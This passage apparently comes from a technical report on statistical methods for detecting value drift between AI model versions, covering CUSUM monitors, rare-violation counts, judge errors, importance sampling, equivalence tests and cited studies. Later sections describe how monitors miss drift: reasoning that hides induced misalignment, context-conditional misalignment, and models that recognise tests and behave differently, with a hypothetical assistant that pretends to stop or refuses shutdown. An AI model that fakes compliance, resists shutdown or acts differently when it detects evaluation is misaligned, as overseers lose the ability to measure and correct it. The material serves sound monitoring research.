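In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether monitors could detect a fall in accuracy within a single conversation. Three models tracked budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns and were asked a question at every turn. In some conversations, the questions became harder or easier at set times. The drift in accuracy therefore came from the questions, not from an update or a change in values.

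Şenol developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, in conversations where each turn came with a correct summary of the record so far. The rules detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 drifting conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. Detection was low partly because the rules couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change often came at turn 34. A revised CUSUM without that limit detected the change in 14 of 18 conversations for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. But it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable Llama conversations, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini, on which Şenol had set the threshold.

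Thresholds transfer badly between models, as the value monitor shows. If another model normally violates the value 8% of the time, the CUSUM built for 5% will raise a false alarm after a little over 400 answers. If its normal rate is 2%, the total will still sink towards zero after that rate doubles to 4%, and the monitor will almost certainly miss the change. A new version of the same model can cause the same problems, so a developer who approves a new reference has to set the threshold again. Xie similarly argues that once a monitor detects a new regime, guarantees calibrated on the old one may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

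When the models saw the full conversation instead of a summary, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder. There was no stable period to use as a baseline. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers became slightly more alike as its accuracy fell, so a consistency monitor would have given no warning.

The streams were also too short. In Şenol's simulations, one 100-turn conversation gave an 80% chance of detection only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, while the real drops were between 10 and 30. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. On real pooled data, CUSUM detected all three patterns of change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two stable pooled streams for checking false alarms, and CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's. Even no false alarms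 in two streams would have been consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

### Twelve monitors at once

Pooling combines streams that should all show the same change, but the weekly assistant's twelve value dimensions may change separately, so each has its own monitor. If the monitors are independent and each has an average run length of 67 weeks, the first false alarm comes after about five and a half weeks on average.

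To get back to 67 weeks, the developer can give each monitor an average run length of 120,000 answers. This adds about 120 answers, or less than one week of checks, to the delay in detecting a rise to 10% (ln(12)/0.0207 by Lorden's formula).

Averaging the twelve e-detectors gives the same protection even if the dimensions are related, as long as the developer updates them together with fresh answers. The alarm sounds when the average reaches 10,000. If only one dimension drifts, its e-detector has to reach 120,000, so the extra delay is still about 120 answers. If four drift together at the same pace, each has to reach only 30,000, and the extra delay falls to 53 answers. The alarm doesn't identify the dimension that changed, but the developer can see which e-detectors have grown and date the change in each one separately.

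## Detecting changes in rare violations

If an assistant gives 3,000 independent answers without violating a value, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no violation is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. For any large number of answers n, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The answers have to be independent, so a hundred answers to each of 30 items don't count as 3,000.

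Detecting a change in a rare rate takes more answers still. The table applies the sample-size formula at 80% power, ignoring variation between items:

| Reference rate | New rate | Answers per version | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,000 | 16 and 36 |
| 0.07% | 0.68% | 1,600 | 1 and 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million | 24 and 47 |

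The first row is the rise Kaplan imagines. The second comes from a study Kaplan cites, in which nine open models became more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The last two rows show that detecting a doubling takes about 70 violations in total, however rare they are. The weekly check collects 150 answers per dimension, so it would take 30 years to collect 235,000.

### Comparing small counts

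Suppose the reference version produces 3 violations in 10,000 answers and the new version produces 11 in 10,000. If the rates are equal, each of the 14 violations was equally likely to come from either version. The coin-toss calculation used in McNemar's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, so the test raises no alarm at the 5% level.

This is the conditional Poisson test. Counts of rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution, and the test takes the total count from both versions as given. It also works when one version has more answers. If the reference gave 90,000 answers and the new version 10,000, each violation has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the new version, assuming both have the same violation rate. With 9 violations from the reference and 4 from the new version, the one-sided p-value is 0.034.

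The normal approximation would have raised an alarm in the first example. The difference of 8 violations has a standard error of √(3 + 11), or 3.7, which gives a p-value of 0.033. Normal intervals for a single rate are also unreliable. When the expected number of violations is 3, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, mostly because its upper limit falls below the true rate when the sample has one violation or none. For 3 violations in 10,000 answers, the exact interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, and the normal one from −0.4 to 6.4.

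The exact method also gives a range for the ratio of the two rates. For 11 violations against 3, it runs from just under 1 to about 20, so the data are compatible with no change and with a twentyfold rise. All of this assumes that the 11 violations didn't come from one or two items.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a judge catches every violation but flags 1 in 1,000 clean answers. At a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, every 10,000 answers produce about ten false flags and one real one. If violations double, the flags rise from about 11 to 12 per 10,000. Detecting that increase takes about 1.8 million answers per version, compared with 235,000 for a judge that makes no errors. If the judge also misses 23% of violations, as Kaplan's judge did with harmful medical advice, the number needed rises to about 3 million.

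Collecting more answers doesn't help if an update changes the judge's error rate. A rise in false flags from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 clean answers would look the same as a doubling of violations.

One remedy is to measure the judge's errors on answers that people have labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. They estimate the share of failures that the judge flags (TPR) and the share of clean answers that it flags (FPR). The earlier formula for a judge's reported rate then gives the flag rate of a model exactly at the limit:

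f = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.

They certify the model only if its flag rate is below f by at least

1.645 × √[f(1 − f)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀],

where n is the number of answers the judge scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled clean answers. The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% error rate.

At low failure rates, the last term dominates. Even with 10,000 labelled clean answers, an FPR of 0.001 has a standard error of about 0.0003, three times the failure rate in the example. Feng and colleagues also derive when a judge with a labelled sample works better than the labelled sample alone. If failures are rare and the judge misses none, the condition is that the FPR must be lower than the failure rate. In the example, the FPR is ten times higher.

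The method is more useful for common failures. In one of the paper's simulations, with a limit of 25%, 100 labelled answers and 10,000 judged ones, accurate judges improved the test considerably. The paper claims guaranteed error control in finite samples, but its theorem includes an extra error term that shrinks only as labelled failures and labelled clean answers accumulate. If 1 in 10,000 answers is a failure, a sample of 100 labelled answers would usually contain none. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures. A developer comparing two versions would also need labelled answers from both, in case the update changed the judge's errors.

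Reviewing the flagged answers a second time is usually cheaper than collecting the extra 3 million answers. With 235,000 answers per version, the judge flags about 260 from the reference and 280 from the new version. A reviewer who doesn't know which version each answer came from reads all 540 and discards the false flags. The comparison is then back to 1 in 10,000 against 2 in 10,000. If the judge misses 23% of violations, the developer needs about 306,000 answers per version.

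The second review can't catch violations that the judge missed. If the new version's violations are harder to recognise, the confirmed rate may fall while the true rate rises. Reading unflagged answers won't reveal this, because only about one in 20,000 would be a missed violation, even at the higher rate. The developer can mix known violations, written in each version's style, into the answers the judge reviews and count how many the judge flags.

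### Prompts chosen to provoke the violation

The developer can also use prompts on which violations are more common. If the rate on difficult prompts rises from 2% to 4%, about 1,140 answers per version are enough.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the violation rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording.

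The result can also depend on how many answers are sampled per request. Angell and colleagues counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer. Llama had fewer of these than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but more with many. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given a harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A developer who compares two versions of a model by this count could therefore get opposite results from small and large samples.

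If the developer chooses prompts on which the old version failed, both versions need to answer them again, because some of those failures happened by chance. The new version may also fail on different prompts. The most harmful rewording of a request about belittling someone because of their gender was different for each of the three models that Angell and colleagues list. Two versions of one model are probably more alike, but searching for prompts with both is still safer. The developer can't convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use without knowing how often users send such prompts.

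### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses an altered model that violates the value often, then weights its answers to correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives k answers, the estimated rate for the original model is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is a violation and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the altered model's. Suppose the developer tells an assistant to stop:

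| Answer | Old version | Altered model | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 99.9% | 49.9% | 99.8% |
| Refuses openly | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Pretends to stop | almost never | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In 100 answers from the altered model, about 50 are open refusals. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated refusal rate for the old version is 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.1%. The standard error is 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 answers for the same precision.

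*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied this approach to language models in a simpler setting. The models had one to four layers and always chose the most probable next token, so only the inputs were random. The task was to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, were calculated from 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could use only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

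But Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's answers. They sample from an altered model, made by adding a vector to the original's internal activations that pushes it towards unsafe answers. They can keep the altered model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 of the altered model's answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 of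 the original's. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The evidence covers only rates high enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary answers, and even those measurements are rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an exact 95% interval of 4.8 to 18 per 10,000. The paper also lists an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

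*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the altered model by retraining the original's weights. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, it reports an average reduction in compute of more than 800 times, with training included. However, with 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-ten-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but detecting a doubling with 80% power requires a standard error of about 17.5% in each version's estimate.

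Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. In the example, a normal "stops" answer has a weight of 0.999/0.499, or about 2. One false flag among the 100 answers adds about 2 percentage points to an estimate of 0.1%, so someone has to check the flagged answers before the developer computes the estimate.

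### A new kind of violation

The last column of the table shows what can go wrong when comparing versions. The new version still refuses openly 0.1% of the time, but it also pretends to stop 0.1% of the time, so its total violation rate has doubled. The developer reuses the altered model built for the old version, and that model pretends to stop in only one of every 1,000 answers.

About 90% of the time, 100 answers from the altered model contain no pretence, and the estimate for the new version stays at 0.1%. When a single pretence appears, its weight is 0.001/0.001 = 1, and the estimate jumps to 1.1%. The average over many repetitions is the correct 0.2%, but a developer who runs the test once will probably see no drift. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage.

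The developer can reduce it by building an altered model from each version and pooling their answers. Every answer then gets one weight for each version, with the pooled probability as q. This also pairs the versions, since both estimates use the same answers. If a tenth of the pool comes from the unaltered new version, no answer's weight for that version can exceed 10. But those unaltered answers reveal an unexpected kind of violation no faster than ordinary sampling does. The method also needs both versions' probabilities for every answer, which most outsiders can't get.

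Angell et al. and Yang et al. estimate risks for one model at a time, so the savings have not yet been shown to carry over to comparisons between versions.

### Splitting promising answers

Splitting takes all its answers from the original model but spends more effort on those that seem to be heading towards a violation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a version that works as follows:

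1. Start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and let the model write the first few words of each.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in a violation. Suppose 2 look promising and 98 don't.
3. Redraw each group to give it 50 members, sharing out its total weight. The 50 promising copies now weigh 0.02/50 = 0.0004 each, and the others 0.98/50 = 0.0196.
4. Let the model continue, regrouping now and then, and finally add up the weights of the answers that violate the value.

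If a tenth of the promising answers end in a violation and none of the others do, there are about 5 violations, and the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. This matches the true rate, at which 100 ordinary answers would have only an 18% chance of containing at least one violation. But copies of one partial answer share the same beginning, so five violations among them are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

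The savings in practice were small. For one story prompt, a small model's continuation was toxic about 1.2 times in 100,000. Sampling with the best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the answer and a toxicity score later, was equivalent to drawing 2.16 times as many ordinary answers. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was worse than ordinary sampling, at 0.38 times. The 2.16 figure may be partly luck, because it is the best result from several groupings tested. At this toxicity rate, detecting a doubling takes about 1.9 million ordinary answers per version, and a gain of 2.16 in both versions would still require about 900,000 per version.

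Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. The spread of its estimates over 40 runs implies a gain of about 0.6, which is worse than ordinary sampling and far below the published gains of 10 to 20. The two papers used different models and prompts, and this event was rarer than those in Angell and colleagues' tests, so the published gains may not apply to events this rare.

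One advantage of splitting for comparing versions is that its answers come from the version under test. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after collecting the answers, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Their best estimate from the same answers was 28.5, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1. The experiment changed the definition of a violation rather than the model, but it shows the same weakness in an altered model aimed at one kind of violation.

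Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations. They write a small probability as a product of larger ones, so a 1 in 10,000 event might become four stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success. Their method usually had less bias than extrapolation from activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. It relies on a distribution fitted to one model's activations, so a developer would have to refit the distribution after every update, and a worse fit could look like drift.

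### Forecasting the worst prompt

A small test may contain none of the prompts that will cause the most trouble in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the worst prompt among many more than they test. They first measure each prompt's probability p of producing a violation and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

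ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest p is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. Between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line through these two points, −ln p falls by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The highest p would then be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and about 13% among 100,000.

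Jones and colleagues tested this on four models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts are too rough to reveal a doubling, and they depend heavily on a few prompts. If the new version's highest p were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 13% to 29%, even though only one prompt's p had changed. A developer comparing versions should test the same prompts on both and use the forecast to judge how much a confirmed difference would matter in wide use.

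Angell and colleagues also report reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, using their own estimates of p. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings into 30% for fitting and 70% for testing. Both sets probably contained rewordings of the same requests, so the test was easier than forecasting for new requests.

### Graded scores as a stand-in

Estimating p by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. For the weekly assistant, the sentence might be "I will not stop." If its probability rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the developer can see the change without sampling any answers. A developer with access to token probabilities can easily make paired comparisons across items and versions. But a new version might refuse to stop more often but in different words, and Jones and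 colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a fixed sentence may not reflect how likely the behaviour is.

A judge's grades can also be used to detect changes in rare violations. Suppose the grades follow a normal curve and a violation is an answer more than 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, which happens once in 10,000 answers. If the whole curve moves down by 0.18 standard deviations, the violation rate doubles. Detecting that shift in the mean takes about 490 answers per version, while detecting the doubling by counting violations takes 235,000.

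Tracking the mean grade can detect a change in rare violations with fewer answers than counting them, but only if the extreme answers move with the typical ones. If a particular phrase in a prompt triggers the violation, the rate could double without any visible change in the mean. The mean could also fall just because the assistant had become a little less polite. A shift in grades is therefore a reason to look for violations, but an unchanged mean doesn't show that the violation rate has stayed the same.

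### Counting the answers between violations

Monitoring live conversations can provide far more answers than a weekly test. When violations are rare, most daily rates would be zero, so charting the number of answers between consecutive violations is more useful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the gap averages 10,000 answers.

A single short gap between violations is weak evidence that the rate has changed. Suppose violations normally occur once in 10,000 answers, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever two occur within 50 answers of each other. About one violation in 200 would raise a false alarm. If the rate doubled, about one violation in 100 would raise the alarm, so detecting the change would take about 500,000 answers on average.

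CUSUM does better because it combines successive gaps. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the total falls by 0.0001 with each clean answer, but not below zero, and rises by ln 2, or 0.693, with each violation. The developer only has to update it when a violation occurs:

| Gap (answers) | Total before the violation | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 2,500 | 0.74 | 1.43 |
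| 6,000 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 2.12 |

With an alarm threshold of 4.6, a false alarm occurs about once every 4 million answers. If the violation rate doubles, the alarm goes off after about 100,000 answers, which include about 20 violations. An assistant that gives 20,000 answers a day would reach that point in five days.

As before, CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. Estimating a normal rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 20% takes about 25 violations, or 250,000 answers. If the true normal rate is 1.2 in 10,000 but the estimate is 1 in 10,000, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every million answers.

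The chart should include only violations that a second reviewer has confirmed, because otherwise false positives would outnumber real violations ten to one. The developer should also count at most one violation per conversation, because otherwise a single user who repeats a provocative prompt seven times could set off the alarm.

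## Interpreting an alarm and interpreting silence

Suppose 5% of the assistant's updates cause real drift, and the developer's test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 cause drift, and the test detects 40 of them. The other 950 change nothing, but about 48 of them set off the alarm anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is right is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%.

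A 5% false-alarm rate means that 5% of unchanged models set off an alarm. People often misread it as the share of alarms that are false, so they expect 95% of alarms to be real. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* applies the same calculation to laboratory experiments in which 10% of hypotheses are true. With 80% power, 64% of positive results are right, and with 30% power only 40% are.

The share of alarms that reflect real drift depends heavily on how often updates cause drift, which the developer rarely knows. If 20% of updates cause drift, 80% of alarms are correct, but if 1% do, only 14% are. Running all twelve tests without correcting for multiple comparisons makes alarms less reliable. If one dimension drifts in 5% of weeks, only about 9% of the weeks with an alarm would contain real drift.

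Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, recommends a stricter threshold, p ≤ 0.001, to anyone who wants fewer than 5% of their discoveries to be false. In the example, about 94% of alarms would then be correct, but the test would detect only 31% of the drifts instead of 80%. It is usually better to keep the more sensitive test and check each alarm.

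### Checking an alarm

The developer should first repeat the null comparison, with two new sets of answers from the reference version and two from the updated one. If either version differs from itself about as much as the versions differed from each other, the alarm is probably noise or a fault in the setup. One null comparison in twenty will exclude zero by chance, so the size of the gap matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

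The next step is to rule out changes in the judge, the prompts and the serving software. Changing the scoring rule alone can have a large effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's responses to a set of mathematics problems, and the measured accuracy went from 23% to 57%. Rescoring both model versions' saved answers with the same judge guards against such scoring effects.

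Prompts are easy to check if the developer saved them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026 whether to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The advantage of founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. The two prompt files were byte-for-byte identical, so the prompts weren't the cause. Facchini suggests a change in how OpenAI served the model, but only as an interpretation, and hadn't recorded the model name that the server returned with each answer in 2025. A developer can test for such a change by running both versions on the same server in the same week. Outsiders often can't, because they may no longer have access to the older model. Of the four models in Facchini's first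 audit, only this one was still available by the same route a year later.

If the alarm survives these checks, the developer should test the suspect dimension on fresh items. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, looking for differences between two models on one set of prompts and testing them on a separate set. In the example, a second alarm from a test with the same error rates raises the probability of real drift from 46% to 93%. If the second test is silent, the probability falls to 15%, which is still three times that of a typical update. These figures hold only if the two tests make independent errors. A faulty judge would distort both results, so the developer should check the judge first.

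The last step is to estimate the size of the drift and compare it with the tolerance, the largest drift the developer will accept. This estimate should use only the fresh items, since the first estimate is probably too large. Suppose 120 fresh items give a standard error of 1.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points. A measured fall of 9 points has a 95% interval of 6.1 to 11.9, all of it beyond the tolerance, so the developer should hold back the update. A fall of 6 points has an interval of 3.1 to 8.9, so the drift is real but could still be within the tolerance, and the developer needs more items to find out.

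Some real differences are too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models. None was larger than 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin. That margin would be far too wide for measuring whether a model accepts oversight.

### What silence rules out

In the same example, only 1.1% of the updates that pass the test have drifted. But that figure applies only to drifts large enough for the test to detect 80% of the time, and smaller ones pass more often. An upper bound on the size of any undetected drift is more useful.

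The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. For oversight with a tolerance of 5 points, it works as follows:

1. Test the hypothesis that acceptance fell by 5 points or more.
2. Test the hypothesis that it rose by 5 points or more.
3. Declare the versions equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

The worked example had a fall of 4 points with a standard error of 3. That is 1 point, or 0.33 standard errors, from a fall of 5, which gives a p-value of 0.37. It is 9 points, or 3 standard errors, from a rise of 5, which gives a p-value of 0.001. Equivalence depends on the larger p-value, which is too high here, so the developer can't declare it. Running two tests doesn't double the error rate, because a drift beyond the tolerance can be on only one side, and a false declaration of equivalence requires an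 error in the test for that side. The result always matches the earlier check with the 90% interval, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out.

The developer can also turn the calculation around and ask for the smallest tolerance that the data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results this way. The bound is

size of the measured drift + 1.645 × standard error,

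or 4 + 4.9 = 8.9 points for oversight. So the silent weekly test leaves room for a fall of nearly 9 points. The preprint says that this removes the choice of tolerance from the researchers' hands, but somebody still has to decide whether 8.9 points is acceptable. The bound also never reaches zero, because no statistical procedure can confirm that two versions are exactly alike, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains.

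Proving equivalence takes more items than people expect. If the model hasn't changed at all, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of at most the tolerance divided by 2.93. For oversight with a 5-point tolerance, that means about 93 items instead of 30. If the true drift is 2 points, it takes about 185. (Singh publishes tables of sample sizes based on a divisor of 2.49, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing when nothing has changed.)

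Many claims of equivalence don't meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems, their average scores differed by only 0.6 points, but about 9% of the answers went from right to wrong and nearly as many from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a developer who declares two versions equivalent on average should still report how many items got worse and how many better.

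Kaplan, who trained two small models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, gives a bound for each null result on self-interest. All figures are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Measured drift | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against its control | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| The same, second training run | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | 4.3 |
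| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against its control | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama, correct medical advice against the original | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama, prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to +3.4 | 6.4 |

Only the top two rows rule out a drift of 5 points. The third row probably isn't a true null, since the drift grew to 15 points when half of the data was harmful. The 2.9-point bound leaves out differences between servers, which can reach about 3 points. In the worst case, including them would raise the bound to almost 6 points, above the 5-point limit.

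### Drift that appeared only with reasoning off

The 75% version in the top row looked unchanged because Qwen was reasoning before it answered. When Kaplan switched reasoning off and asked the same trained model the same questions, it was 30 points less aligned on self-interest than its control.

| Share of harmful training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
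| Self-interest drift, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading (% of full shift) | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The internal readings come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Published code finds a direction in them that separates power-seeking responses from others, and Kaplan measured how far each trained version had moved along it. At the 75% harmful dose, both the internal reading and the behaviour with reasoning off had moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points at the same dose.

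The internal readings don't measure harm by themselves. Training on correct advice didn't make the model's answers less aligned, but it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it. Two training runs on the same data differed by 16% of the full shift, so the exact match at 71% is partly luck.

Kaplan then limited how long the model could reason, by cutting it off after a set number of tokens and making it answer:

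| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 75% harmful (points) | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Drift, 100% harmful (points) | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
| Aligned rate of the control | 84% | 94% | 95% | 97% |

A few sentences of reasoning, usually unfinished, removed about four-fifths of the drift at 75% harmful. A reasoning limit of zero uses the same prompt as switching reasoning off, yet the drift was 21 points here, 23 in a later run and 30 in the main experiment. The drift was large every time, but the 30-point figure may be somewhat high.

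### Why reasoning might hide drift

Kaplan offers several explanations, all of which could be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so training may mostly have changed how the model answers directly. If so, any reasoning phase would return the model to habits that training had barely changed. Kaplan tested this by replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence. At 75% harmful, the drift fell from 23 points to about 15, compared with 5 after real reasoning. The evidence that filler hides any drift is weak, since only one of four such comparisons excluded zero. A better test would be to include reasoning in the training examples and see whether the effect disappears.

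Reasoning may also reactivate the model's original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning hid more drift than filler did. Kaplan found little evidence for the alternative explanation, that the reasoning is misaligned and only the answer looks acceptable. At 75% harmful, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. However, Kaplan had validated the judge used for this check on answers, not on reasoning.

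Part of the effect arises because reasoning raises every version's score towards the ceiling, which leaves less room for differences. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main cause. With reasoning off, the harmful training divided the odds of an aligned answer by about five. The same change with reasoning on would have lowered the aligned rate from 97% to about 84%, which the test would easily have detected.

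Reasoning doesn't always improve alignment. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of alignment failure rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with 4,096 reasoning tokens in one Qwen3 model, and from 3.1% to 5.4% in a larger one. Developers should therefore test both settings rather than assume that one is safer.

Asking the model not to reason isn't enough. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small reasoning model not to reason on 500 mathematics problems, and it still wrote 575 tokens on average. In Kaplan's study, fewer than half that many tokens were enough to hide most of the drift. The developer needs a setting that ends the reasoning phase, and should check the output.

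Kaplan's study is a single-author preprint about two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The drift came from deliberate training on bad advice rather than a provider's ordinary updates, and most doses had only one training run. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift. The large gap between reasoning on and off is convincing for this Qwen model, especially since it also appears in the medical answers. It is unknown whether drift is hidden as completely in larger models.

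### Contexts the items don't cover

Silence is evidence only about the situations that the test items put the model in. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, 25% were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43%. A developer who knows what data went into an update can add versions of the test items that resemble it.

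The hardest case is a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. If both versions accept oversight whenever they notice a test, the measured drift is zero however they behave with real users. More items, a better judge or a sequential method would only measure the test behaviour more precisely. An update that makes the model better at noticing tests could look like an improvement in its values. The null comparison can't reveal any of this, because the model recognises the test equally well in both sets of answers.

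Current models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of both. The models' AUROC, the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each company's family did best. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models act on what they recognise. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often in answers that mentioned a test, though this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Other researchers added or removed such mentions in open models' reasoning and found small effects at most.

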